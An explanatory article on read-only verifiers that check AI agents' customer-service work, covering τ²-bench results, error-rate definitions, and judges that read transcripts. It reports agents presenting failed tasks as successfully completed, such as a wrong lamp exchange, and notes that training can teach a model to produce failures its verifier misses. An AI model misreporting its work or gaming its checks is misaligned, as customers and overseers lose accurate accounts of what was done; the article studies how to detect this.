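# Read-only verifiers for AI agent tasks: catching invalid work and withholding correct work

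## What a read-only verifier judges and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools to look up and change records, often while talking to a user. A read-only verifier is a separate model call or program that examines what the agent did, without changing anything, and returns a verdict on whether to accept the result. A company can use the verdict to hold back bad work before a customer relies on it. Researchers use verdicts to score agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, and developers use them to choose which attempts to train a model on. In all these uses, the verifier can accept incorrect work or reject correct work, and the two errors are rarely equally harmful.

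### A lamp exchange

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes a conversation that shows the problem. A customer named Mei Kovacs wants to exchange her medium-brightness desk lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent, running on GPT-4o, checks the stock and offers her two lamps with AC adapters, one of medium brightness at $135.24 and one of low brightness at $143.02. She picks the medium one. The agent lists the details, gets her confirmation, files the exchange and tells her that the request "has been successfully processed". The order record now holds a lamp as bright as the one she is returning.

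An *episode* is the whole attempt, from the first message to the point where the conversation stops. Its *transcript* is the recorded messages, tool calls and tool results. The *environment state* is what the shop's database contains afterwards, here an order with the status "exchange requested" and the item number of the wrong lamp. The *completion claim* is the agent's closing message. This episode is *invalid* because the stored result does not meet the task's requirements. The claim is literally true, since an exchange did go through and the customer agreed to it, so a verifier has to compare the brightness of the two lamps to find the fault.

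Studies differ on what counts as a claim of completion. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, searched the closing messages of failed episodes for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", and classed 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks as "false success". In most of the other failures, the agent admitted that it could not do the task or handed over to a person; some were ambiguous. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, use a coarser rule that treats a task as claimed complete if the agent or the customer ended the conversation normally. That rule also counts episodes in which the agent says "I can't help with this" before the customer leaves, so the two studies' figures do not cover quite the same episodes.

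### What "read-only" rules out

The shop in the lamp example has tools that only read, such as the one that fetches an order, and tools that write, such as the one that files an exchange. A read-only verifier may use the reading tools or no tools. It may not call the writing tools, fix the work, or send the agent back for another try.

This restriction makes the verifier's contribution easy to isolate. The verifier gives its verdict after the episode ends, so it can change only which episodes get through, not how many are correct. If a checker also made repairs, correct results could increase because it spotted faults or because it fixed them, and it would be impossible to separate the two effects using a single success figure.

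The drawback is that the verifier judges the work only after the agent has acted. Zhang, Xu and Chen point out that a rejection at the end may leave earlier refunds and cancellations in place. To *withhold* a result means to refuse to release it as finished, so withholding the lamp exchange would leave the wrong lamp on the order. The agent could not easily correct this, because the exchange tool accepts only orders marked "delivered" and the first exchange has already changed that status. In another episode that Yao and colleagues print, an agent tries a second exchange on the same order, gets an error, and has to transfer the customer to a human.

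### τ²-bench and its hidden check

Much of the evidence on verifiers for this kind of work comes from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. It keeps the retail and airline tasks and adds telecom support, where the customer also has tools and can, for instance, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone. The retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has seven tools that write to the database and six that read from it.

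In each task, a language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. The lamp instruction includes the customer's name, postcode and wishes, and directs her to exchange only the lamp, not a water bottle, if the agent asks for confirmation. The agent receives its tools and a policy document. The retail policy requires it to authenticate the customer first, get an explicit yes before changing the database, and collect all the items for an exchange before filing it, because the tool works only once per order.

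When the conversation ends, a program scores it. The author of the task has recorded in advance the database writes that a correct agent would make, and the program compares the final database with the one those writes produce. If the customer also needed to hear something, such as a price, the program searches the agent's messages for it. The reward is the product

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

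where each factor is 0 or 1, so one wrong item number is enough for a zero. The route does not matter. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which uses the same kind of scoring, notes that many different sequences of steps can be correct as long as they end in the target state, and that a single check on the end state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Yao and colleagues themselves warn that a reward of 1 may be necessary without being sufficient: an agent that files a return without asking for the customer's consent breaks the policy and can still score full marks. τ²-bench allows further criteria, among them assertions about the final state and statements about the conversation in plain language, and each task uses a subset of them.

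A hidden test of this kind is a *reference check*. The study treats its result as the truth, though it can be wrong, as a later section discusses. The check is possible because the benchmark's designers tried to give every task exactly one right outcome. They wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, rewrote it to remove any ambiguities, and repeated. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. The simulated customer can still make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 50 retail conversations, and the annotators found customer errors in 20. In 6 of these, the error made the task impossible to complete.

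Before a customer contacts a real shop, nobody has written down which lamp should end up on her order, so there is no answer key. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed ordering agent on conversations for a Singapore coffee brand, and had to establish the truth by having people read full transcripts and tool calls. That is possible for a study, but reviewing every order this way would cancel much of the saving from using an agent, so deployments turn to a verifier that works without an answer key.

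### Four outcomes and four rates

In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks and claims completion every time. The reference check finds 60 attempts correct and 40 invalid. A verifier that cannot see the reference check accepts 61 and rejects 39.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Invalid | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

A read-only verifier can move an episode between columns but not between rows. Four rates, each with its own denominator, measure how well it does this.

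| Rate | Denominator | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Catch rate: invalid episodes that the verifier rejects | all invalid episodes | 30/40 = 75% |
| Wrongful withholding rate: correct episodes that it rejects | all correct episodes | 9/60 = 15% |
| False-pass rate: invalid episodes claimed complete and accepted | all episodes | 10/100 = 10% |
| Share of accepted work that is correct | all accepted episodes | 51/61 = 84% |

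In these terms, the verifier that Zhang, Xu and Chen tested on retail tasks had a catch rate of 61% and a wrongful withholding rate of 17%.

The catch rate and the wrongful withholding rate depend mostly on the verifier, while the false-pass rate and the share of accepted work that is correct depend heavily on the agent. Suppose the same verifier checks a weaker agent that gets only 20 of 100 tasks right, and it still catches 75% of invalid episodes and withholds 15% of correct ones. It now accepts 17 correct episodes and 20 invalid ones. The false-pass rate has doubled to 20%, and the share of accepted work that is correct has dropped from 84% to 46%, even though the verifier is the same. A low false-pass rate can therefore mean a good verifier or a good agent. It is more useful to compare the false-pass rate with the rate for the same episodes without a verifier, which is 40% for the stronger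 agent here and 80% for the weaker one.

Episodes without a completion claim complicate the count. Suppose that in 4 of the 10 invalid episodes in the "accepted" column, the agent ran out of steps without presenting the task as done. The verifier did not reject these episodes, but there was nothing to release, so they are not false passes, and the false-pass rate falls to 6%. The catch rate stays at 75% because its denominator is all 40 invalid episodes, whether or not the agent claimed completion. A study that dropped the four from the denominator would report 30/36, or 83%, for the same verdicts.

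### Two meanings of "recall"

Papers usually report *precision* and *recall*, and both depend on which outcome counts as positive. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 episodes by web-browsing agents and measured how well language-model judges agreed with them. They count a success as positive, so recall is the share of successful episodes that the judge recognised. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei define recall as the share of real defects that the judge caught. Their judge caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. A judge that accepts everything has a recall of 100% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

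"False positive" also has opposite meanings. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for accepting an incorrect answer. Someone who monitors for defects would use it for an alarm over correct work. The conversions below assume that every episode includes a completion claim.

| Reported term | If "positive" means success | If "positive" means error |
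|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 − wrongful withholding rate (85%) | catch rate (75%) |
| Precision | share of accepted work that is correct (84%) | share of rejected work that is invalid (77%) |
| False-positive rate | 1 − catch rate (25%) | wrongful withholding rate (15%) |
| False-negative rate | wrongful withholding rate (15%) | 1 − catch rate (25%) |

Recall of successes does not, on its own, yield the catch rate, because the two describe different rows of the two-by-two table. The conversion needs the precision $P$, the recall of successes $R$, and the share $p$ of all episodes that are correct:

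$$\text{catch rate} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

With the invented figures ($p = 0.60$, $R = 0.85$, $P = 51/61$), this again gives a catch rate of 75%. One of the GPT-4o judges in *AgentRewardBench* has a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so its wrongful withholding rate is 16.9%. Its catch rate would be about 85% if 30% of the episodes were correct and about 64% if half of them were, so precision and recall alone do not determine the catch rate. The defect counts in *Catching One in Five* cannot be converted to these rates, because one episode can contain several defects and one problem can recur across many episodes.

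### Which error hurts which use

In scoring a benchmark the two errors pull in opposite directions. The verifier in the example accepts 61 episodes out of 100 where 60 are correct, which looks like superb accuracy and is really 10 mistakes offsetting 9. For the weaker agent it reports 37% where the truth is 20%. If $c$ is the catch rate and $w$ the wrongful withholding rate, the measured success rate is

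$$(1-c) + (c-w)\,p,$$

so a true gap of 40 points between the two agents shrinks to 24, which is 40 times $c - w$. The weaker the agents, the more the accepted failures dominate.

A verifier keeps two agents in the right order as long as its error rates are the same for both, but they may differ. On WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the experts in Lù and colleagues' study gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The benchmark's own rule-based check gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, and a GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%. The rule-based check was too strict and the GPT-4o judge too lenient, and both reversed the ranking. For scoring, then, error rates that differ between agents do more damage than a high rate of either error that is the same for all agents.

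When a verifier selects training data, accepting a failed episode usually does more harm than rejecting a correct one. In rejection fine-tuning, developers train a model only on the episodes that a verifier accepted, so the model learns to imitate any failures among them. Rejecting a correct episode mostly wastes computing, and more attempts can replace it, unless the verifier keeps rejecting the same kind of good solution. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure for this reason. None of the language-model judges they tested got above 70%, so roughly three in ten or more of the episodes such a judge lets into the training set are failures.

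The balance changes when the verdict itself serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from those that score above the group's average. A correct attempt has an expected reward of $1-w$ and an invalid one $1-c$. Subtracting the group average leaves the model to learn from the difference between them, $c-w$. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers in training, expresses this difference as 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which is 0.60 in the example. By this formula, a one-point rise in wrongful withholding shrinks the difference exactly as much as a one-point rise in missed errors, provided the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the work is correct. That condition fails if the model learns to produce the failures its verifier overlooks.

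When a verifier decides whether to release work, accepting a failure usually does more harm than withholding a correct result. The customer believes the matter is settled, and Advani notes that nobody looks again until the damage has built up. Wrongly withholding a result causes a delay and takes some staff time, and whoever picks up the case must notice that the exchange has already gone through, or they may file it again. In the invented batch, the verifier prevents 30 false passes and holds up 9 correct results. Ignoring the cost of running it and the work of handling the 30 rejected failures, the verifier does more good than harm unless holding up a correct result is more than about three times as harmful as a false pass.

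## An end-of-episode check on customer-service tasks

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang and colleagues tested a very simple read-only verifier on τ²-bench, with each of six models checking its own work. The 61% catch rate and 17% wrongful withholding rate mentioned earlier are this verifier's averages across the six models, which behaved so differently that the averages describe few of them well.

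### How the check works

An agent harness is the software around a model that supplies plans, manages tools or checks results. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with several harnesses, starting from a plain agent that has only its tools and instructions. One version adds a single component, a check after the conversation has ended. It has four steps:

1. The program passes on only the episodes that count as completion claims, which here means every conversation that ended normally.
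2. The program takes the last eight messages between the customer and the agent (or fewer, if the conversation was shorter) and cuts each one to 300 characters.
3. It sends this text to the same model that acted as the agent, in a separate call, and allows an answer of up to 200 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.
4. If the answer contains the word INCOMPLETE, the program rejects the episode. Any other answer counts as acceptance.

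The verifier reads at most 2,400 characters of dialogue, or roughly 400 words. It cannot query the database, so it depends on what the customer and the agent wrote. In the lamp exchange, the customer says early on that she wants a less bright lamp. If more than eight messages follow, the verifier no longer sees that request. It sees only the agent listing a lamp, the customer agreeing to it and a confirmation that the exchange went through, none of which looks wrong.

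Because the check accepts by default, an episode passes if the model spends its 200 tokens on reasoning without reaching a verdict, or if it describes a fault in words other than the expected ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many such answers there were, so a low catch rate could reflect a model's wording as well as its judgement.

### Results on the retail tasks

The retail experiment used 16 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks and up to three runs of each task per model. The models were Claude Haiku, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-4 Air, GLM-4 Flash and Qwen Turbo. Zhang and colleagues obtained 229 of a possible 288 episodes with the verifier.

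| | Rejected | Accepted | No completion claim | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 16 | 76 | 0 | 92 |
| Invalid | 83 | 48 | 6 | 137 |
| Total | 99 | 124 | 6 | 229 |

The verifier rejected 83 of 137 invalid episodes (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). The false-pass rate was 20.96% (48 of 229 episodes). Without the verdicts, it would have been 57.21%, because all 131 invalid episodes with a completion claim would have passed. The plain agent had a false-pass rate of 58.30% in separate runs. Because the rates without verdicts were about the same in both sets of runs, almost all of the drop from 58.30% to 20.96% came from the rejections.

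Of the results that the agents presented as finished, 41% were correct. That share rose to 61% among the results that the verifier accepted for release, but nearly two in five of these were still wrong.

Some of the 83 catches were probably easy. If only about half of the failures here were false success, as Advani found on retail tasks, many of the 131 invalid "claims" were open admissions of failure or handovers to a person, and rejecting those does not protect anyone from a false assurance. Other episodes barely began. In a separate experiment on planning, Zhang and colleagues found that 24 of the 307 episodes in each of two groups had only two messages, because the simulated customer left in its first reply. A verifier that sees the whole of such a conversation can easily tell that nothing was done. The published counts do not separate these cases from convincing false claims, for which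 the catch rate may be well below 61%.

Errors by the simulated customer have the opposite effect. Barres and colleagues found that these errors made the task impossible in 13 of 100 airline conversations, about the same share as on retail tasks. If the simulated customer asks for the wrong item and receives it, the reference check marks the episode invalid, but a verifier that reads only the dialogue cannot catch the error because the dialogue looks complete.

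The reference check also contained mistakes. Sierra, the company where Barres and colleagues developed the benchmark, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the retail and airline tasks when it released a new version, τ³-Bench. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their copy of the tasks included these corrections. Because each model repeats the same 16 tasks, one faulty task could affect up to 18 of the 229 episodes.

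### The same rates, model by model

Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of rejections for each model, but it can be calculated from other rates in their appendix. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, ran 48 episodes, of which 30 were correct and 18 invalid. It claimed completion in 46 and had 14 false passes. All six episodes without a claim across the experiment were invalid, so 2 of DeepSeek's 18 invalid episodes never reached the verifier. Subtracting those 2 and the 14 false passes from the 18 leaves 2 rejections. The same subtraction for the other models gives the derived counts below, and their totals match the published ones.

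| Model (agent and verifier) | Correct | Invalid | Invalid, no claim | Invalid, rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 38% |
| GLM-4 Air | 24 | 24 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| GLM-4 Flash | 4 | 44 | 3 | 29 | 66% |
| Qwen Turbo | 4 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 86% |
| Claude Haiku | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 100% |
| All | 92 | 137 | 6 | 83 | 61% |

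The catch rate ranges from 11% to 100% across models, although the Claude figure comes from only six episodes. It is highest for the models that did worst as agents. GLM-4 Flash and Qwen Turbo produced more than half of the invalid episodes but only 8 of the 92 correct ones, while the two DeepSeek models and GLM-4 Air produced 80 of the correct ones. The 61% therefore mainly reflects results for GLM-4 Flash and Qwen Turbo on invalid episodes, and the 17% mainly reflects results for the DeepSeek models and GLM-4 Air on correct ones. A company that deploys one model with this check is unlikely to get both figures.

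To estimate how much of the difference between 61% and 17% comes from this mixture, suppose that no model could tell good work from bad, and that each rejected correct episodes at the same rate as invalid episodes with a completion claim. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 2 of its 16 invalid claims, so it would withhold about 4 of its 30 correct episodes. DeepSeek V4 Flash would withhold about 10 of 26, GLM-4 Air about 15 of 24, and the remaining three models together about 10 of 12. In total, the models would withhold 39 of 92 correct episodes, or 42%.

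The actual number was 16, so the models reject correct work less often than invalid work. But the fair comparison for the 17% is 42%, not the 63% of all invalid claims that the verifier rejected. Accounting for the mixture shrinks the gap from 46 points to 25.

The smaller gap also agrees better with other evidence. Advani tested five language-model judges with five styles of prompt on 9,876 τ²-bench transcripts and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65. For a verdict that is only yes or no, the equivalent figure is halfway between 0.5 and 1 when the gap is 50 points, and in general it is

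$$\frac{1 + \text{gap}}{2}.$$

A 46-point gap corresponds to 0.73, well above Advani's best judge, and a 25-point gap to 0.62. The judges in the two studies did not answer exactly the same question, but both studies suggest that models discriminate weakly when they judge this kind of work from the conversation.

The reason the models differ is less clear. GLM-4 Flash may be a stricter judge than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its failures may also be easier to see, because a weak agent may stop with the request plainly unresolved, while a stronger one may appear to finish the task but get one item wrong. Each model judged only its own episodes, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Having one verifier judge the episodes of all six agents would separate them.

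Zhang and colleagues also scored each model on nine short exercises in detecting failures, but the scores give little help in predicting how much a model benefits from the verifier. If anything, the verifier reduced false passes less for models with higher scores. However, leaving out GLM-4 Flash nearly triples the estimated size of this association, and six models are too few to establish a pattern. Models that rarely present bad work as finished also have fewer false passes for a verifier to remove.

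The breakdown shows why the false-pass rate alone is a poor way to choose a model. With the verifier, the rate falls from 85% to 9% for Qwen Turbo, from 85% to 25% for GLM-4 Flash, and only from 33% to 29% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-4 Flash ends with a lower rate than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it releases 12 wrong results and at most 4 correct ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro releases 14 wrong and up to 30 correct. A customer of GLM-4 Flash would usually receive nothing, and at least three in four of the results that customers did receive would be wrong.

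Zhang and colleagues report the 16 wrongful rejections only as a total and had not yet put the episode records online, so the number of correct results each model released is unknown. Given that total, Claude Haiku, GLM-4 Flash and Qwen Turbo could have rejected all 12 of their correct episodes, in which case their high catch rates could come from rejecting almost everything.

### Airline tasks

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small pilot on six of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, with two runs per task. The five models were Claude Haiku, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-4 Air, Qwen Turbo and Doubao Pro. Of 58 episodes with the verifier, 41 were invalid and 17 were correct. The verifier rejected 25 of the invalid episodes (again 61%), but also 7 of the correct ones (41%).

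The two settings had different mixes of models and tasks, so the identical catch rate does not show that the check works equally well in both. The higher withholding rate in the airline pilot is a weak warning, because at the retail rate of 17% the verifier would have withheld 3 of the 17 correct episodes, four fewer than it did. Part of the difference may come from the choice of models, since DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rejected the smallest share of invalid retail claims, was not used in the airline pilot.

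The results include a comparison of false-pass rates with and without the verifier on matching tasks, but no rejection counts by model. The pattern resembles the one on retail tasks. The false-pass rate fell by 92 percentage points for Qwen Turbo and 70 for Claude Haiku, the two models with the lowest success rates in the pilot. It fell by 25 points for both DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-4 Air.

For Doubao Pro, the most successful model, it rose by 10 points. A read-only verifier cannot create false passes, so this rise must come from differences between the two sets of runs. With only ten pairs of episodes, one extra failure is enough to cause a 10-point rise.

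Run-to-run differences can also make the verifier look more effective than it is. Across ten matched pairs of runs on retail tasks, Claude Haiku's false-pass rate fell by 100 percentage points, from ten false passes without the verifier to none with it. In the runs with the verifier, Claude solved four tasks and the verifier rejected the other six results. Forty of the 100 points therefore came from better runs, which the check could not have caused. Counting rejections within the same episodes, as in the retail table above, avoids this problem.

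### Adding the other components

Zhang and colleagues also tested a full stack that combined the verifier with four other components: a prewritten plan for each task, an evaluator that could send work back for repair during the episode, a memory, and an orchestrator that controlled the order and form of tool calls. They compared both versions with the plain agent on the 15 retail tasks that require a change to the database, and gave each of the six models equal weight. The verifier alone avoided false passes in 48.4% of episodes and the full stack in 49.8%. The verifier alone added 0.79 cents to the cost of each episode, while the full stack added 9.47 cents, twelve times as much.

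The success rate with the full stack was 4 points below the plain agent's. When Zhang and colleagues tested the components individually, most did little to prevent false passes. The plain agent's false-pass rate was 58.3%, compared with 57.0% with only the evaluator and its repairs, 56.8% with only the orchestrator, and 50.2% with only the plan. They did not test the memory separately.

The full stack's low false-pass rate also came partly from conversations that never reached a normal end. Of its 142 episodes, 91 were invalid. The verifier rejected 38 of these, 26 became false passes, and the other 27 never reached a normal end. The verifier never examined those 27, so its own catch rate in the full stack was only 42%. With the verifier alone, only 6 of 137 invalid episodes ended without a completion claim. An agent that breaks off before finishing produces no false pass, but the customer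 still has no solution.

Because both versions use the same verifier, comparing them also tests whether the differences between models are consistent. In the full stack, the two DeepSeek models rejected 5 of the 22 invalid results that they had presented as finished (23%), while the other four models rejected 33 of 42 (79%). With the verifier alone, the rates were 25% and 76%. The large gap between the DeepSeek models and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was similar in separate runs.

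The full stack withheld 5 of 51 correct episodes, or 10%, compared with 17% for the verifier alone. This difference may come from the mix of models rather than the stack's other components. The DeepSeek models, which reject little work of any kind, produced 42 of the 51 correct episodes in the full stack but only 56 of 92 with the verifier alone. If each group of models withheld correct work at the same rate in both versions, the totals would imply a wrongful withholding rate of about 4% for the DeepSeek models and 39% for the other four. This is a rough estimate from small counts, and the four models are not alike. Still, it suggests that the same procedure gave some models a verifier that accepts nearly everything and others a verifier that rejects a lot of work, including correct work.

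### What the check itself cost

Zhang and colleagues put the verifier's additional cost at 0.79 cents per episode. This is the difference in average cost between episodes with the verifier and matching episodes of the plain agent, so it includes any effect of differences in conversation length.

Most of the 0.79-cent difference comes from Claude Haiku. Over all its retail episodes, Claude's average cost was 4.27 cents for the plain agent and 9.04 cents with the verifier, a difference of 4.77 cents. The largest difference for any other model was 0.26 cents, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These averages include unmatched episodes, so they do not reproduce the 0.79 cents exactly, but Claude accounts for more than 90% of the total difference.

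Claude's conversations averaged about 83,000 tokens in the runs with the verifier, against 39,000 for the plain agent. The verifier reads a conversation only after it has ended, so it cannot have made the conversations longer. The plain runs were unusually short, even compared with the versions with a plan or an orchestrator, where Claude used around 60,000 tokens. There were only 11 plain runs, at least one ended with the customer's first reply, and none succeeded.

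The token records allow a more direct estimate. Zhang and colleagues logged what share of each model's tokens went to the check:

| Model | Tokens per episode | Share used by the check | Tokens used by the check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97,701 | 0.81% | about 790 |
| Claude Haiku | 83,181 | 0.90% | about 750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75,103 | 0.97% | about 730 |
| Qwen Turbo | 134,563 | 0.34% | about 460 |
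| GLM-4 Air | 79,512 | 0.52% | about 410 |

The last column is the product of the previous two. The table omits GLM-4 Flash because the real values for its cost and the check's share of tokens are missing, and its logs have zeros in their place. The amounts are plausible for a verifier that reads at most 2,400 characters and writes a short answer.

If the check's tokens cost as much as the average token in the same episode, the check cost about 0.08 cents for Claude Haiku and less than 0.001 cents for GLM-4 Air. The average over the five models is about 0.03 cents, roughly a thirtieth of the published 0.79 cents. The true amount is probably somewhat higher, because providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. Even at several times this amount, the check would be a very small part of an episode's cost.

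The comparison with the full stack has the same weakness. The factor of twelve is the ratio of two differences between sets of runs, and Claude accounts for most of each, with only 7 episodes in the full stack and 10 with the verifier alone. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had almost complete coverage in each version, the full stack added about 7.2 cents and the verifier alone added 0.26 cents, a factor of nearly 28. The full stack is clearly much more expensive, but how much more depends on the model.

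The time measurements stop before the verifier starts, so the study does not measure how long a customer would wait for the verdict. The logged cost also excludes the work of people who deal with rejected results.

### After a rejection

Zhang and colleagues did not follow the 99 rejected retail episodes after the verdict to see whether someone could repair them, how long that would take, or whether a reviewer would have recognised the correct ones. They say a future study should track repair, escalation to a person and abandonment.

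The verifier rejected 99 of the 223 retail results that counted as finished, or 44%. If a shop sent every rejected case to its staff, they would receive nearly half of the agent's completed conversations, and about one in six of the cases they received would need no correction. On the airline tasks, the verifier rejected 25 invalid and 7 correct episodes, so more than one in five of the rejected cases would need no correction.

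## Verifiers that read only the transcript

The eight-message check receives so little of each episode that its results are weak evidence of how well a judge could do with the whole record. Many judges receive every message, tool call and tool result, and judges of computer-use agents also receive screenshots. None of these judges can look anything up, so their accuracy depends on what the program puts into the prompt and how well the model uses it.

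### From record to verdict

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, published the full prompt of a judge for a simulated refund desk. A program builds the prompt from four parts:

1. The desk's procedure, in eight rules. The agent must, for example, confirm that the customer is eligible before it moves any money.
2. An instruction to check each step against the procedure, with a warning that a correct final answer does not excuse a faulty step.
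3. A list of six types of fault, with a definition of each.
4. The record: the request, then three lines for each step (the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the result), then the reply to the customer.

The model first writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict of faulty or not faulty, the number of the first wrong step, the type of fault and its confidence in the verdict. The program would count an answer it could not parse as "not faulty", so this judge also accepts by default, but it parsed every answer.

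Other judges use different rubrics. Advani asked each judge only whether the agent had completed the user's task, and each answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1. The judge in *Catching One in Five* gives a pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and can note a suspected bug. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, have a model write a new rubric for every task.

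When a record is long, a verifier's designers have to choose what to leave out. For the classifiers he trained as an alternative to judges, Advani cut the arguments of each tool call to 200 characters and each tool result to 300. Screenshots take up far more space than text, so some judges receive only a selection of them. The judge from WebVoyager, a web-browsing benchmark, receives the last 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge, from another web benchmark called Online-Mind2Web, receives the list of actions, along with the screenshots that a model rated most relevant, but not the final answer.

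### The information limit

A refund issued without the eligibility check can produce exactly the same reply as one issued properly. A judge that reads only the request and the reply then receives identical text in both cases, so it cannot reject the faulty run more often than the clean one, however capable the model is. If $v(\tau)$ is what the judge receives from a faulty run and $v(\tau_0)$ what it receives from the clean version of that run, then

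$$v(\tau) = v(\tau_0) \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{reject} \mid \tau) = P(\text{reject} \mid \tau_0).$$

Two individual verdicts may differ by chance, but they cannot differ systematically. The same limit applies to a judge that reads a shortened transcript. If the only sign of a wrong lamp is an item number at the 400th character of a tool result, and the program cuts results at 300 characters, the judge cannot detect the error. The next section covers judges that can query the database, which do not have this limit.

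Mohammadi measured how good a judge can look despite this limit. A script that always follows the procedure handled a series of refund requests. A program then copied these runs, made one faulty edit in each copy and replayed the result in a fresh environment. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. All 400 labels are exact because the program inserted the faults.

Two judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One read only the request and the reply, and was instructed not to treat unseen steps as evidence of a fault. The other read the full record and used the prompt described above.

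| Inserted fault | Reply changes? | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: Δ | Full record: flagged | Full record: Δ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | no | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
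| Stops early and sends a holding message | yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | – | 0% | – |

The reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of runs with the first four faults, none of which it could see. The column marked Δ exposes the problem. It gives the *paired discrimination*, which compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

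$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_{0,i})\bigr],$$

where $f$ is 1 if the judge flags the run and 0 if it does not. A judge that flags every faulty run and no clean one scores +1. A judge that flags both versions equally often scores 0.

According to the published counts, the reply-only judge flagged 13 of the test set's 17 clean refunds at full price. Suppose someone deletes the eligibility check from all 17 runs. The customers still receive the right amount and the same replies, so a judge that gives the same answer to the same text flags the same 13 runs. Its recall of defects is 13/17, or 76%, which would look respectable on its own, but its paired discrimination is 13/17 − 13/17 = 0. The full-record judge flags all 17 faulty versions and none of the clean ones, so its paired discrimination is 17/17 − 0/17 = +1.

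The reply-only judge's apparent recall came from where the program had placed the faults. The judge often objected to refunds, but it flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly passed an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request to a person. Two types of invisible fault occurred in all kinds of request, and the judge flagged 34% of them, close to its rate of 33% on clean runs. The other two types could occur only where a refund was due, and the judge flagged about three in four of those faults.

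Comparing all the runs that had these faults with all the clean runs would not have revealed this. The judge could not see the faults, yet it flagged 75 of the 100 runs with a missing eligibility check or a wrong refund, and 33 of the 100 clean runs. By the formula in the previous section, that 42-point gap gives an AUROC of 0.71, higher than any of Advani's judges achieved. The mixture of models inflated the gap for the eight-message check in a similar way. Comparing matched pairs removes this effect.

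Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on newer software for running the same model, recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%. The verifier flagged 23 clean runs, down from 33, and the paired discrimination remained zero.

### When the fault is in the prompt

The full-record judge flagged all 200 runs with the first four faults and none of the 100 clean ones, which shows how much the extra information can help. But it caught only 18% of the invented promises, although they were plainly visible. In one run, the reply ended with a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which appeared nowhere else in the record. The judge found that all six steps followed the procedure and called the run clean with a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. The program chose from four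 invented sentences. The judge caught the one about an apology voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in a combined 42 runs.

The judge's results depend on its instructions as well as the information it receives. Mohammadi gave the judge the full record but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. The judge's paired discrimination on the first four faults fell from +1.00 to +0.69. It still caught every missing eligibility check and every wrong refund, but only 32 of 50 invented products and 6 of 50 repeated order lookups. When told to check each step, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, but on matched pairs it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

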